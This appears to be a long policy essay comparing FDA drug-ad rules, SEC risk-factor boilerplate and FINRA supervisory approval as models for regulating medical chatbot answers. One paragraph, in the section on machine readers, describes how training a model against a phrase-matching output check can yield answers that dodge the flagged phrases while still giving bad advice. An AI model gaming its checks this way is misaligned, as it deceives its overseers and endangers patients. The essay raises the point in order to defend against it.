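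Words that make no factual claim can also create an impression. In February 2026 OPDP objected to a television ad for the pill form of Wegovy, which Novo Nordisk sells for weight loss. RAPS (2026) reports that the ad called it the first and only pill of its kind for losing weight and keeping it off. In OPDP's view, the ad as a whole implied that the pill worked better than the injections. pharmaphorum's *Novo Nordisk's Wegovy pill ad 'misleading', says FDA* quotes OPDP's objection to the phrases "live lighter" and "a way forward", which OPDP also read as promising emotional relief that no study had shown.

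The test leaves a lot to the reader's judgment, and OPDP's judgment has critics. In July 2026, OPDP objected to emails to doctors about Beyfortus, an antibody that protects babies against RSV, a respiratory virus. The emails referred to "RSV disease", but FDA approved the product to prevent RSV disease of the lower respiratory tract. The same emails also included the full approved wording. Levy and Koblitz, lawyers who write for a blog about FDA law, call the July letters "filler" and doubt that the material confused anyone.

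They have a point about Beyfortus, since a doctor who prescribes it is unlikely to rely on one phrase in an email. The Niktimvo objection is much stronger, because a patient choosing a treatment would surely want to know that the typical response lasted less than two months. All of these are FDA's allegations, not court findings.

A disclaimer rarely makes up for a misleading claim. In 2025 OPDP objected to survival figures on a website for the cancer drug Lytgobi because the trial had no comparison group. The site carried a disclaimer that the results "may not be interpretable", but OPDP found this inadequate, according to Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities 2025 Year in Review* (2026). Telling the patient to consult a doctor probably wouldn't make up for a chatbot's misleading answer either.

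### Off-label promotion, the main workaround

Doctors can prescribe a drug off-label, for uses its label omits, but the company generally can't promote it for those uses. A new use can be worth billions, and getting it onto the label takes trials that may fail, so companies have a strong incentive to promote it anyway.

The largest cases against them ended in settlements with the US Justice Department. Those cases mostly relied on the False Claims Act, under which a company can owe the government money for causing public insurers to pay for prescriptions they shouldn't have covered. Employees who report the conduct can receive a share of the money recovered.

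| Company and year | Total paid | Off-label conduct in the case |
|---|---|---|
| GlaxoSmithKline, 2012 | $3 billion | Promoting the antidepressant Paxil for children, and Wellbutrin for weight loss and other uses |
| Pfizer, 2009 | $2.3 billion | Promoting the painkiller Bextra for uses and doses that FDA had declined to approve |
| Johnson & Johnson, 2013 | $2.2 billion | Promoting the antipsychotic Risperdal for older people with dementia, among others |

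The totals also cover other conduct. GlaxoSmithKline's, for example, includes claims that it withheld safety data about a diabetes drug and misreported prices.

Recent cases are subtler. In May 2026 OPDP objected to emails about Sucraid, an enzyme for a rare inherited problem with digesting sugar. Covington reports that the emails asked doctors whether they had patients with "unresolved IBS-like symptoms". IBS is irritable bowel syndrome, which is far more common. The emails never recommended Sucraid for IBS, but OPDP objected because a doctor could easily conclude that it was suitable for that use.

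Banning all communication about unapproved uses would also hurt patients, as the outdated labels of old cancer drugs show. FDA's final guidance of January 2025 therefore describes how a company may lawfully give health care providers journal articles, clinical guidelines and similar material about unapproved uses, along with its own presentation of an accompanying article. The studies must be scientifically sound. The company must state that FDA hasn't approved the use, disclose serious risks and keep the material separate from its advertising. If it does all this, FDA doesn't intend to treat the communication alone as evidence that the company is selling the drug for a new use.

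The 2025 guidance covers only communication with health care providers. A company's chatbot for doctors might share an article under it, but its chatbot for patients could not. The company would need to know who is asking, and a checkbox where users say they are doctors is weak evidence.

The risk of off-label prescribing depends largely on the evidence behind it. Radley and colleagues (2006) estimated that 21% of US office prescriptions for 160 common drugs in 2001 were off-label, and that 73% of these had little or no scientific support. Eguale and colleagues (2016) followed about 46,000 patients in Quebec and found that off-label prescriptions without strong evidence had a 54% higher rate of side effects than on-label ones. The rate for off-label prescriptions with strong evidence was about 10% higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

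Patients who receive off-label drugs may be sicker or have run out of other options, so the prescriptions may not have caused the whole difference. Still, the results suggest that a drug's label is only a rough guide to which uses are supported by evidence. A chatbot that refuses every off-label question would withhold information about the many weakly supported uses, but also about the well-supported ones that a cancer patient may need to understand.

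### From five letters a year to dozens in a day

OPDP usually sends an untitled letter, in which it describes a violation and asks the company to stop. A warning letter is more serious and includes a threat of further action, but neither type of letter carries a fine.

For years, FDA sent very few enforcement letters about drug promotion. Hall Render's *A Turning Point for OPDP* (2025) counts five in each of 2023 and 2024. On September 9, 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum on drug advertising and FDA announced a crackdown. Published totals for 2025 differ widely. Hall Render counts nearly 100 letters in September alone, while King & Spalding's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) counts more than 200 for the year, 74 of them to drug manufacturers.

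FDA's *Untitled Letters*, the agency's own list, gives a firmer count for OPDP. It excludes warning letters.

| Period | Untitled letters from OPDP |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 5 |
| 2025, through November 24 | 60, of which 52 carry the date September 9 |
| December 2025 | 3, from Covington |
| January to late July 2026 | 21, from Levy and Koblitz |

The firms' totals differ mostly because they counted different things. King & Spalding's larger total includes 58 warning letters, also dated September 9, about unapproved versions of weight-loss and erectile dysfunction drugs. Most of those went to online sellers and clinics, not to makers of approved drugs.

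The 52 untitled letters of September 9 covered only 40 products, because FDA sent two or three letters about some of them. It would previously have combined these, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Crackdown on Rx Drug Promotion Ramps Up with Release of Letters*. The blog adds that officials appear to have taken no more than 15 minutes to sign the first 40 letters it saw. It is unlikely that anyone weighed the net impression of each ad in that time, although staff may have prepared the letters earlier.

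The letters may not change drug promotion much. On September 9, 2025, FDA sent letters about Amvuttra, a heart drug, and Photofrin, a light-activated cancer treatment. It closed those cases, then sent another letter about each drug in the spring or early summer of 2026. According to Covington, FDA also sent letters about Anktiva, a bladder cancer drug, in both years. The later letters may concern material already in use in 2025, so they don't prove that the companies ignored FDA. But they suggest that a letter about one ad doesn't lead a company to fix all the others.

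Enforcement of this kind would be too slow for a company's chatbot and would cover too few of its answers. OPDP can watch a television ad once and know what millions of people saw, but a chatbot could write a different answer for each patient. FDA would see none of those answers unless someone kept the transcripts and sent it a sample.

### The plan to make TV ads list every risk

Print ads for prescription drugs must include a "brief summary", which usually covers every risk on the label. Television and radio ads can instead mention the major risks and make "adequate provision" for people to find the rest, such as by giving a website or toll-free number. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Proposes to Eliminate “Adequate Provision” Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising* (2026) explains that the standard has existed since 1969, but that television advertising began growing rapidly only after FDA clarified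 in 1997 how to comply.

FDA now plans to abolish adequate provision and expects to publish a proposed rule in December 2026. The US health department calls it a loophole that lets companies withhold vital safety information. Without it, an ad would have to include the whole brief summary. Latham & Watkins thinks this could amount to a ban because few companies could afford such long ads.

Critics doubt that viewers would learn more. Levy and Wasserstein (2026), in *Coming Soon*, quote FDA's own earlier advice on print ads for consumers, which recommended "the most important risk information rather than an exhaustive list", even though people can read a print ad at their own pace. Zywicki (2026), in *FDA’s Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again*, objects on free-speech grounds and sees the de facto ban as the real aim. The consumer group Public Citizen, by contrast, objects because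 it wants an outright ban. It petitioned for one in July 2026, arguing that neither new rules nor tougher enforcement can prevent the harm (Worst Pills, Best Pills, *Public Citizen Petitions the FDA To Ban Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs*).

The critics are right that labels list too many side effects for anyone to remember the important ones after hearing them all read out. If the government wants fewer drug ads, it should argue for that openly.

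A chatbot can handle this problem better than a television ad by giving the main risks first and the rest when the patient asks. But it shouldn't hide the main risks behind a link. In March 2026 OPDP objected to a website for Lucemyra, an opioid-withdrawal drug, partly because readers had to click a heading to see the safety information.

### The free-speech case against the rules

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's control over what companies say. In Virginia State Board of Pharmacy (1976), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on advertising drug prices, largely because consumers have an interest in receiving the information.

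Central Hudson (1980), a case about advertising by an electric utility, set the test that courts still use for commercial speech. Such speech is protected only if it concerns lawful activity and is not misleading. To restrict protected commercial speech, the government must show that it has a substantial interest and that the restriction directly advances that interest and is no more extensive than necessary.

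Companies that want to promote off-label uses argue that the use itself is lawful, since doctors may prescribe off-label. The government replies that selling a drug for a use without adequate directions on its label is a crime called misbranding, and that promotion is only evidence of the use the company intends. Courts routinely accept a person's words as evidence of intent.

Companies also argue that their claims can be true and not misleading even without FDA's approval. The government answers that nobody can tell whether a claim is true until someone has run the trials. For example, doctors in the 1980s gave many heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, for plausible reasons, until a randomized trial found that two of the drugs increased deaths. The government's answer applies to weakly supported claims, but not to a claim that rests on a large, well-run trial that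 FDA hasn't yet reviewed.

Another premise is that the law singles out particular speakers. A professor may recommend an off-label use at a conference, but a sales representative may not repeat the recommendation. In Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that barred drug marketers from using data on doctors' prescribing but let others use it. The Court held that a law aimed at certain speakers and certain content is subject to heightened scrutiny. The government can answer that a drug company, unlike a professor, profits from each sale and controls much of the evidence.

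The last premise is that a ban on truthful promotion does little good and goes too far. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted this in United States v. Caronia (2012). It voted two to one to overturn the conviction of Alfred Caronia, a sales representative who had promoted the narcolepsy drug Xyrem for other conditions. The majority reasoned that it makes little sense to keep information from doctors who may prescribe off-label anyway. It suggested alternatives such as disclaimers or limits on off-label prescribing.

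The government's best reply is that if a company could win approval for one narrow use and then advertise the drug for everything else, it would have little reason to run further trials. A disclaimer can't replace the missing trial results. The majority in Caronia didn't fully answer this argument, and the dissenting judge warned that the ruling threatened the whole system of drug approval.

Caronia binds federal courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and the government never asked the Supreme Court to review it. The majority also left room to prosecute false or misleading promotion, and to use speech as evidence of intent in a properly argued case. FDA's 2018 and 2025 guidances avoid some of the conflict by permitting much of the truthful speech that companies would otherwise go to court over.

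### Could a government require approved wording?

Requiring a chatbot to display an approved sentence is easier to defend than forbidding it to display anything else. Under Zauderer (1985), the government can generally require advertisers to disclose factual, uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. A rule requiring a drug company's chatbot to show the label's warning about ibuprofen would probably survive a legal challenge.

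A rule forbidding the company to use any other words would face the Central Hudson test. The company could cite the consistency standard as proof that a less restrictive rule exists, since FDA has let companies choose their own words under it for years.

The developer of a general chatbot is harder to regulate in this way, because it isn't selling the drug and the chatbot's answer about warfarin isn't an advertisement. A state can't easily avoid this problem by treating the answer as professional advice. In NIFLA v. Becerra (2018), the Supreme Court refused to give professional speech less protection as a category and ruled against a California law that made pregnancy centers post a state-drafted notice. The Court went further in Chiles v. Salazar (2026), holding that Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors, as applied to a counselor's talk therapy, regulated speech based on viewpoint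 and needed stricter scrutiny than the lower courts had applied. A rule about drug interactions is far less contentious than either law, but a state would still have to justify dictating the words.

These cases all concern people speaking, and courts haven't settled whether a model's output counts as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida considered the question in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. The judge declined to hold at that early stage that the output was speech, but allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

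Users' rights may matter more than the model's status, as consumers' interests did in the case about drug prices. The uncertainty also affects some designs more than others. An answer that a pharmacist wrote and a chatbot retrieves is plainly human speech, but text that a model composes for one patient has a weaker claim to protection. A government might therefore find it easier to restrict free generation than to dictate the contents of a response library.

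### What FDA has said about drug companies' chatbots

FDA has given drug companies little specific direction on chatbots. None of the titles in its June 2026 list of promotion guidances mentions AI or chatbots. The closest are two 2014 drafts, one on submitting interactive promotional media to FDA and the other on platforms with little space for text.

The existing rules would probably apply anyway, and recent enforcement suggests that FDA would hold a company responsible for its chatbot's answers. In 2025, FDA sent warning letters to Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk over Oprah Winfrey's television special about weight loss. King & Spalding reports that neither company had sponsored the program, yet FDA attributed to them the statements of medical consultants who had received their funding and appeared to be speaking independently. A company would have much weaker grounds for disowning the answers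 of a chatbot it built and put on its own website.

The filing requirement is harder to apply. A company with a response library can send FDA every answer on the day it goes into use, but a company whose model writes freely has no finished text to send until the model answers a patient's question. FDA could accept a description of the system with a sample of its answers, but it hasn't said whether it would. Until it does, a drug company has a good practical reason to choose stored answers, even if a current model would usually write better ones.

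## Company disclosure, where the topics are required and the words are not

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) prescribes the topics of a listed company's annual report but not the wording, so nobody can check the report against approved text the way FDA can compare a drug ad with an approved label. Companies generally cover the required topics, but they also fill many pages with boilerplate, standard text with little information about the company.

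### Who writes the report and who reads it

Regulation S-K, which covers the descriptive parts of a company's filings, lists the required topics as numbered items. Securities Law Blog's *SEC Opens Public Comment On Regulation S-K* explains that the regulation applies to periodic reports and to registration statements, the documents a company files to sell securities to the public.

| Item | What the company must describe |
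|---|---|
| 101 | Its business |
| 103 | Important lawsuits |
| 105 | The material risks of investing in it |
| 303 | Its results, including known trends that are likely to affect them |
| 402 | What it pays its top executives |

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Optimizing the U.S. Public Company Disclosure Framework* (2026) discusses disclosure items that have no materiality threshold. A company has to respond to these items even when the answer is immaterial.

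The company's lawyers and finance staff write the text, and its chief executive and chief financial officer certify the periodic reports. SEC staff must review each listed company's filings at least once every three years. If they think a passage is vague or incomplete, they send a comment letter, and the company either revises the text or defends it. The staff don't judge whether the investment is good. A prospectus, the document that offers securities to investors, must carry a notice on its cover that the SEC has not approved the securities, and it is a crime to claim otherwise.

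Most of the pressure to write accurately therefore comes from the threat of lawsuits. If a registration statement contains a material falsehood, investors can sue the company under Section 11 of the Securities Act without proving intent to deceive. For other statements, they mostly rely on Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against fraud, and must show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly.

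### Quiet periods and plain English

The law is stricter when a company is selling securities. The company generally may not offer them before it files a registration statement, and the SEC counts publicity that builds interest in the securities as an offer. After filing, but before the SEC lets sales begin, the company can talk to investors but can make written offers only in permitted formats. The SEC has relaxed these limits, especially for large companies and for conversations with institutional investors.

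In 2004, Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's shares went on sale. Google added the interview to its prospectus and warned that it might have to buy back shares if a court found that the interview had violated securities law. A company can't retract a magazine interview, but it can accept legal responsibility for the contents by including them in its prospectus. A chatbot's operator could do something similar by filing the chatbot's transcripts, although few operators would choose to.

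Since 1998 a plain-English rule has also governed the style of the most important parts of a prospectus, including the risk factors. The company must use short sentences, everyday words and the active voice, and avoid legal jargon. The rule makes text easier to read but can't make it informative. For example, "We face strong competition, which could hurt our sales" follows the rule, but almost any company could print it.

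### How two or three pages became fifteen

In 2005 the SEC extended the requirement to disclose risk factors from prospectuses to annual reports. Paul Atkins, who now chairs the agency, voted for the change as a commissioner. In a February 2026 speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, he recalls that the commissioners expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". Risk factors are now one of the longest sections of the average annual report.

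The SEC tried to shorten risk factor sections in 2020. It replaced "most significant" risks with "material" ones, told companies to put generic risks at the end under their own heading, and required a summary from any company whose risk factors exceed fifteen pages. Some companies cut their text to avoid the summary requirement. Many more kept the long version and added the summary, according to a study by Deloitte and University of Southern California researchers that Atkins cites, and at many large companies the section grew.

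The page limit failed because companies found it easier to write a summary than to decide what to delete. A company that deletes a risk may have to explain why to a court if the risk later materializes.

### The safe harbor for forecasts

Forecasts are often wrong, and investors who lose money on them sometimes sue. In 1995 Congress gave companies a safe harbor, a rule that protects a speaker from liability under stated conditions. The U.S. Code protects a company in private lawsuits over a forecast if the company identifies it as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements identifying important factors" that could make the results differ. It also protects the company if the forecast was immaterial, or if the investors can't prove that the company knew it was false.

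The law firm Paul, Weiss (2010) explains that meeting any one of these conditions is enough. Under a literal reading, a good enough warning protects even a forecast the company knew was false. The safe harbor doesn't cover initial public offerings or lawsuits by the SEC.

In Slayton v. American Express, the court considered what makes a warning meaningful. American Express had lost $182 million in the first quarter of 2001 on high-yield debt, the bonds of companies with weak credit. In May it told investors that it expected losses for the rest of the year to be substantially lower. In July it announced a further charge of $826 million.

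American Express had warned of a "potential deterioration in the high-yield sector" that could cause more losses. A federal appeals court found this too vague in 2010. Under the standard it applied, as summarized by the National Law Review, a company must prove that its warning was extensive, specific to the company and tailored to the forecast. The court also noted that American Express had kept the same wording after learning that its problem was getting worse.

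American Express won despite its weak warning and paid only legal fees. The court dismissed the case because the investors hadn't adequately alleged that the company knew its forecast was false, according to SEC Actions' *Meaningful Cautionary Language Under the PSLRA*.

Lawyers sensibly concluded that warnings should be better. Latham & Watkins' *Second Circuit Wades Into the PSLRA Safe Harbor* (2010) recommends "specific, robust and dynamic" language. But two other rulings give lawyers a reason to list more risks. In Harris v. Ivax (1999), an appeals court protected a company that had warned of risks comparable to the one that occurred, but not of that risk itself. In Asher v. Baxter (2004), another court refused to dismiss a case early because the company might have left out a major risk it knew about.

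Companies also have a financial reason to add standard sentences. In a hypothetical case, if a sentence costs $500 to draft and check and reduces the chance of losing a $50 million lawsuit by 1 in 10,000, it saves $5,000 on average, ten times its cost. The company's calculation leaves out the burden on readers of one more sentence.

Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021) found that courts and SEC staff were less likely to judge risk factors inadequate when the text was longer and more standard. This may be because longer lists include more of the risks that matter, but a company's lawyers would still conclude that longer, more standard text is safer.

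### How much information is left

Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) produced the best-known measurement of the growth in annual reports. The median report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. They used software to sort the text into 150 topics, based on which words tend to appear together. Just three topics accounted for virtually all the growth: fair-value accounting, internal controls and risk factors. New accounting and disclosure requirements explained most of the growth. Over the same period, the reports became more repetitive, less specific and harder to read, and shared more standard phrases with one another.

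Companies also add the same topics at the same time. The Conference Board (2025) found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a material risk from AI in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. AI probably does affect most large companies, so the warnings aren't necessarily empty. But an investor learns little about one company from a warning that most of the others also give.

Specific text is more useful. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) counted the names, places, dates and amounts of money in each risk factor section and divided the total by the section's length. Share prices reacted more strongly to reports with more specific risk factors, and analysts could better judge how risky the company was. The measure doesn't distinguish relevant names from irrelevant ones, so a company could raise its score by listing its office addresses.

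Required risk factors still have some value. Campbell and colleagues (2014) found that riskier companies disclosed more risks, and that companies emphasized the kinds of risk they faced. Nelson and Pritchard (2016) compared reports from before and after the 2005 requirement. When disclosure was voluntary, companies likely to face lawsuits listed more risks, updated them more often and wrote more readably than others. The gap narrowed afterwards because companies less likely to be sued improved. Requiring a chatbot to cover certain topics would probably help most where the operator would otherwise have taken the least care.

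Changes to boilerplate can be informative. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared the wording of each US company's filings with its earlier ones from 1995 to 2014. It simulated buying shares in companies whose filings had changed little and betting against those whose filings had changed a lot. The best version of the strategy used changes to risk factors and earned 1.88% a month more than standard models of risk would predict. Prices barely moved when the reports came out, so investors apparently overlooked the changes until bad news arrived.

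One example is Baxter, which in early 2010 reworded passages about its infusion pumps and the FDA. That spring the FDA ordered a recall of the pumps, and Baxter's share price fell. The 1.88% comes from the most profitable of several versions and ignores trading costs, so a real investor would have earned less. Publishing a record of every change is easy, and the owner of a response library should do it because readers who have seen an answer many times won't notice that one clause is new.

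### Writing for machine readers

Software reads the whole of a 50,000-word report, which few people do. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that automated downloads of annual and quarterly reports from the SEC's website rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016. Companies whose reports attracted more automated downloads produced reports that were easier for software to process.

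Companies also changed their vocabulary. In 2011 Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial writing, and investment firms used such lists to score reports automatically. Companies whose reports were often read by machines then used fewer words from that list. They didn't cut back in the same way on words that appear only in an older, general-purpose list of negative words, so it's unlikely that they simply had better news to report.

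This is a serious problem for an output check, which compares generated text with approved text or rules before the user sees it. If the check looks for known phrases, training a model to pass it may produce a model that avoids those phrases but still gives the bad advice. This can happen without the developer intending it, because training rewards any answer that passes. Keeping part of the check secret would help, as would having pharmacists read a random sample of the answers that passed.

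Software also changes what readers see. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023) had GPT-3.5 summarize management's discussion of results and transcripts of calls with analysts. They defined bloat as the share of the text that the summary removed:

$$\text{bloat} = 1 - \frac{\text{length of summary}}{\text{length of original}}$$

A 10,000-word document with a 2,500-word summary has a bloat of 0.75. Summaries were often more than 70% shorter than the originals, yet they explained share price movements better than the full text did. Companies with more bloated documents had less efficient prices and a wider gap between informed and uninformed investors. GPT-3.5's training data may have included later news about some of these companies, which could have made its summaries look better than they would have at the time.

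A patient might likewise ask an AI assistant to shorten a drug company's approved answer about warfarin. If the warning about ibuprofen is fourteenth in a list of twenty warnings, the assistant may well drop it.

### The SEC's reforms of 2026

The SEC is now trying to shrink its list of required topics. *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) compares the growth of the rules since 1982 to a gym locker turning into an AI data center. Companies spend $2.7 billion a year filing annual reports, according to a figure from Atkins in Bloomberg Law's *SEC's Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026).

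In May the SEC proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly, according to Mealey's *SEC Proposes Amendments To Allow Semiannual Reporting By Companies On New Forms* (2026). Two more proposals on May 19 would make public offerings easier and extend lighter disclosure requirements to most public companies. Baker McKenzie's *United States SEC proposes significant public offering reforms* (2026) calls them arguably the largest such change in a generation. *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) proposes withdrawing the SEC's climate disclosure rules.

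On November 13, the SEC proposed changes to its executive pay disclosure rules. *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) would focus disclosure on the top executive and the finance chief, require fewer tables and rely more on general principles. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) advises companies to keep following the current rules while the SEC takes comments.

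Two ideas that Atkins floated for risk factors in February are the most relevant to pre-approved language. The SEC or the company could publish a list of risks that affect nearly everyone, such as natural disasters and new laws, and annual reports would refer to it. Atkins compares the list to general terms and conditions. Alternatively, the SEC could create a safe harbor for companies that leave out the effects of well-publicized events likely to affect most companies.

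The shared list is the better idea. Investors could read the boilerplate once, in a reference document, and anything left in the annual report would stand out as specific to that company. The safe harbor addresses the incentive more directly, but it might not go far enough. Jenkins (2026), in *Disclosure Reform*, points out that the SEC can protect companies only from claims under the securities laws, and they face other kinds. A cautious lawyer might therefore keep the generic warnings. Foley & Lardner, in *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026), also asks whether a safe harbor would mean softer enforcement.

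A chatbot could use the shared-list approach today by listing its general limits, such as being unable to examine anyone, on a page that users see when they sign up. The only warning in an answer about ibuprofen would then be about ibuprofen itself.

### Silence and half-truths

In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the Supreme Court answered part of the question of what happens when a company leaves out a required topic.

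Macquarie owned a business that stored liquids in large tanks, including a high-sulfur fuel oil. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5% limit on sulfur in shipping fuel, starting in 2020, and the oil typically contained about 3%. Macquarie didn't discuss the limit in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for the oil was declining, and its share price fell 41%. An investor, Moab Partners, sued under Rule 10b-5(b), arguing that Item 303 had required Macquarie to disclose the trend.

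The justices unanimously rejected the appeals court's view that breaking Item 303 was enough. The rule prohibits false statements and omissions that make a statement misleading. If a company makes no relevant statement, an omission can't make one misleading. SCOTUSblog quotes Justice Sotomayor's comparison with a child who has eaten a whole cake. Telling the parents nothing is a pure omission, while admitting only to having had dessert is a half-truth, which the rule covers.

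Moab objected that companies would escape liability whenever they hid something the SEC required them to disclose. The Court replied that the SEC can still enforce Item 303, that investors can still sue over half-truths, and that Section 11 creates liability for leaving required facts out of a registration statement. Those are real remedies, but the SEC can't investigate every omission. In an ordinary annual report, a company now runs less risk of a private lawsuit by skipping an awkward topic than by discussing it badly.

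Boilerplate that was a fair warning when first written can become misleading if a company keeps using it after the risk it describes has happened. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle SEC charges about its risk factors. The company had warned for more than two years that someone might misuse users' data, when it already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had done so.

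Rule 10b-5 doesn't apply to medical advice, but its distinction between half-truths and silence is useful there too. If the warfarin patient asks about a headache and the chatbot answers that ibuprofen relieves most headaches, the answer is true but leaves out the danger of taking ibuprofen with warfarin. If the chatbot declines to answer, it doesn't mislead the patient, but it doesn't help either. A regulator that punished only half-truths would push operators toward refusing, so it would also need a rule like Section 11 that lists a few facts an answer on a given topic must include and imposes liability for leaving them out.

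An operator also needs to know enough about the patient to recognize a half-truth. The sentence about headaches is adequate for someone who takes no other drugs, but the chatbot would have to ask about blood thinners before answering, so a required question is at least as useful as a required warning.

### Disclaimers on model answers

A chatbot's disclaimer is the counterpart of a company's risk factor, and by one measure such disclaimers have become rare. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) sent 500 common patient questions, three times each, to models from five developers in early 2025. They counted as disclaimers only statements that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice.

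| Year of the model's release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it is a weak baseline. Even that model included a disclaimer in only 0.3% of its answers about drug safety and interactions, so the warfarin patient would hardly ever have seen one. The rate for answers about mental health was 80.7%.

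Sharma and colleagues also tested X-rays, mammograms and photographs of skin, and report that the rate of disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The second number doesn't fit their own results. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26.0% to 68.8% of images, depending on the type, so the average for the four 2025 models would be near 10% even if the other three gave none. That is still a substantial decline from 2023.

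Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, and including it gives almost the opposite result. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) put 227 patient questions to four models in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers contained such advice. Developers seem to have replaced "I am not a doctor" with "see a doctor", which is arguably an improvement, since it tells patients what to do.

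But advice that appears in 97% of answers can't do much to help patients decide what to do. About a third of the questions described problems that people could initially manage at home, and the models usually told those patients to see a doctor too. The models were much more selective about telling patients to get help urgently. The four models gave this advice 213 times in total, and only 15 of those answers (7%) went to patients with low-urgency problems. These counts are approximate because GPT-4o rated the answers, including its own, and its ratings agreed only moderately with doctors' ratings for some models.

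The frequency of disclaimers also depends heavily on the prompt. In *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations*, which tested questions about Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness, between 1.3% and 77.3% of answers included cautionary statements, depending on the model and instructions. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays, although Sharma and colleagues found very few in the same model's answers about other images by late 2024. An operator can therefore get nearly any rate by changing the instructions.

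Disclaimers should appear more often on answers that are more likely to be wrong. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* checked whether they did in ten fictional eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, there was almost no correlation between how often answers to a case carried a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful. Ten cases are too few to be conclusive, but users of that model would have been unwise to take a missing disclaimer as a sign that an answer was safe.

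It is also unclear whether disclaimers change what people do. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) had people ask voice assistants about medical problems and randomly added a message telling them to talk to a physician before acting. Reis and colleagues report that those who heard it were significantly more likely to contact a professional, but they also cite a 2025 study suggesting that disclaimers alone may have little effect. The voice-assistant message told people what to do next, and they had probably not heard it hundreds of times before.

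### Would a required disclaimer become boilerplate?

Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to the severity of the case. A rule requiring disclaimers would be easy to enforce, but it would probably discourage adapting them, because an operator could comply in an afternoon by having software attach the same sentence to every answer. The disclaimer rate in the paper's table would rise to 100%, and patients would soon stop reading the sentence.

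Legal protection would make this worse. If a state shielded chatbot operators that gave "meaningful" warnings, their lawyers would collect every warning that had survived in court and attach them all, as securities lawyers did. The state could reduce the damage by making the operator prove that the warning fit the answer, as the court required in Slayton, and by withdrawing protection from any operator that learned of a problem and did not change its wording.

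A regulator could check whether warnings are tailored to the patient by using pairs of questions that differ in one fact. For example, a patient who takes warfarin and a patient who takes no other drugs could both ask the same question about ibuprofen. If both receive the same warning, it is boilerplate.

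## Broker communications, which a supervisor approves before use

A US brokerage firm can write its advertisements in its own words, but a supervisor must approve each one before customers see it. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates brokers under the SEC's oversight, sets this requirement. People who want a human to check a chatbot's answers are proposing a similar safeguard, and FINRA's figures give some idea of how much such a check misses.

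### Three classes of communication

FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, the text of the rule, sorts written communications by who receives them.

| Class | Who receives it | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Retail communication | More than 25 retail investors within 30 days | A registered principal approves it before use, with some exceptions |
| Correspondence | 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days | The firm supervises it under written procedures, usually without reading each item first |
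| Institutional communication | Only institutions, such as banks, governments and large pension plans | The firm supervises it under written procedures |

A registered principal is a supervisor who has qualified for the role, and that qualification must cover the product. For example, a principal licensed only for mutual funds and variable insurance contracts can't approve an ad for a business development company, a type of fund that invests in smaller businesses. The firm must keep a copy of each retail communication with the approver's name and the date.

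All three classes of communication must be fair and balanced and must not contain false, exaggerated or misleading claims. A drug company's reviewers can check an ad against the approved label, but a principal usually has no such text and has to judge the net impression of the whole communication.

Two exceptions to prior approval matter for chatbots. One covers retail communications that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products, such as a summary of the day's market news. The other covers posts in an "online interactive electronic forum", such as replies in a social media thread. Firms supervise both the way they supervise correspondence, through training and later checks.

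### Filing with FINRA

Firms must also file some retail communications with FINRA. During its first year of membership, a firm must file anything it publishes on a website or in other public media at least 10 business days before using it. The same deadline applies to fund advertisements with performance rankings that the fund company devised, and the firm cannot use those until it has made any changes FINRA asks for. Firms must file most other fund advertisements within 10 business days after first use.

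A firm doesn't have to file the same material with FINRA twice. If FINRA has already received a template, the firm can update the statistics and add factual descriptions of past market events without filing again. Under FINRA's guidance, a new color scheme or a change in a fund's name doesn't require a new filing either. A firm can also use another firm's advertisement without its own principal's approval if FINRA has reviewed the advertisement favorably and the firm doesn't materially alter it.

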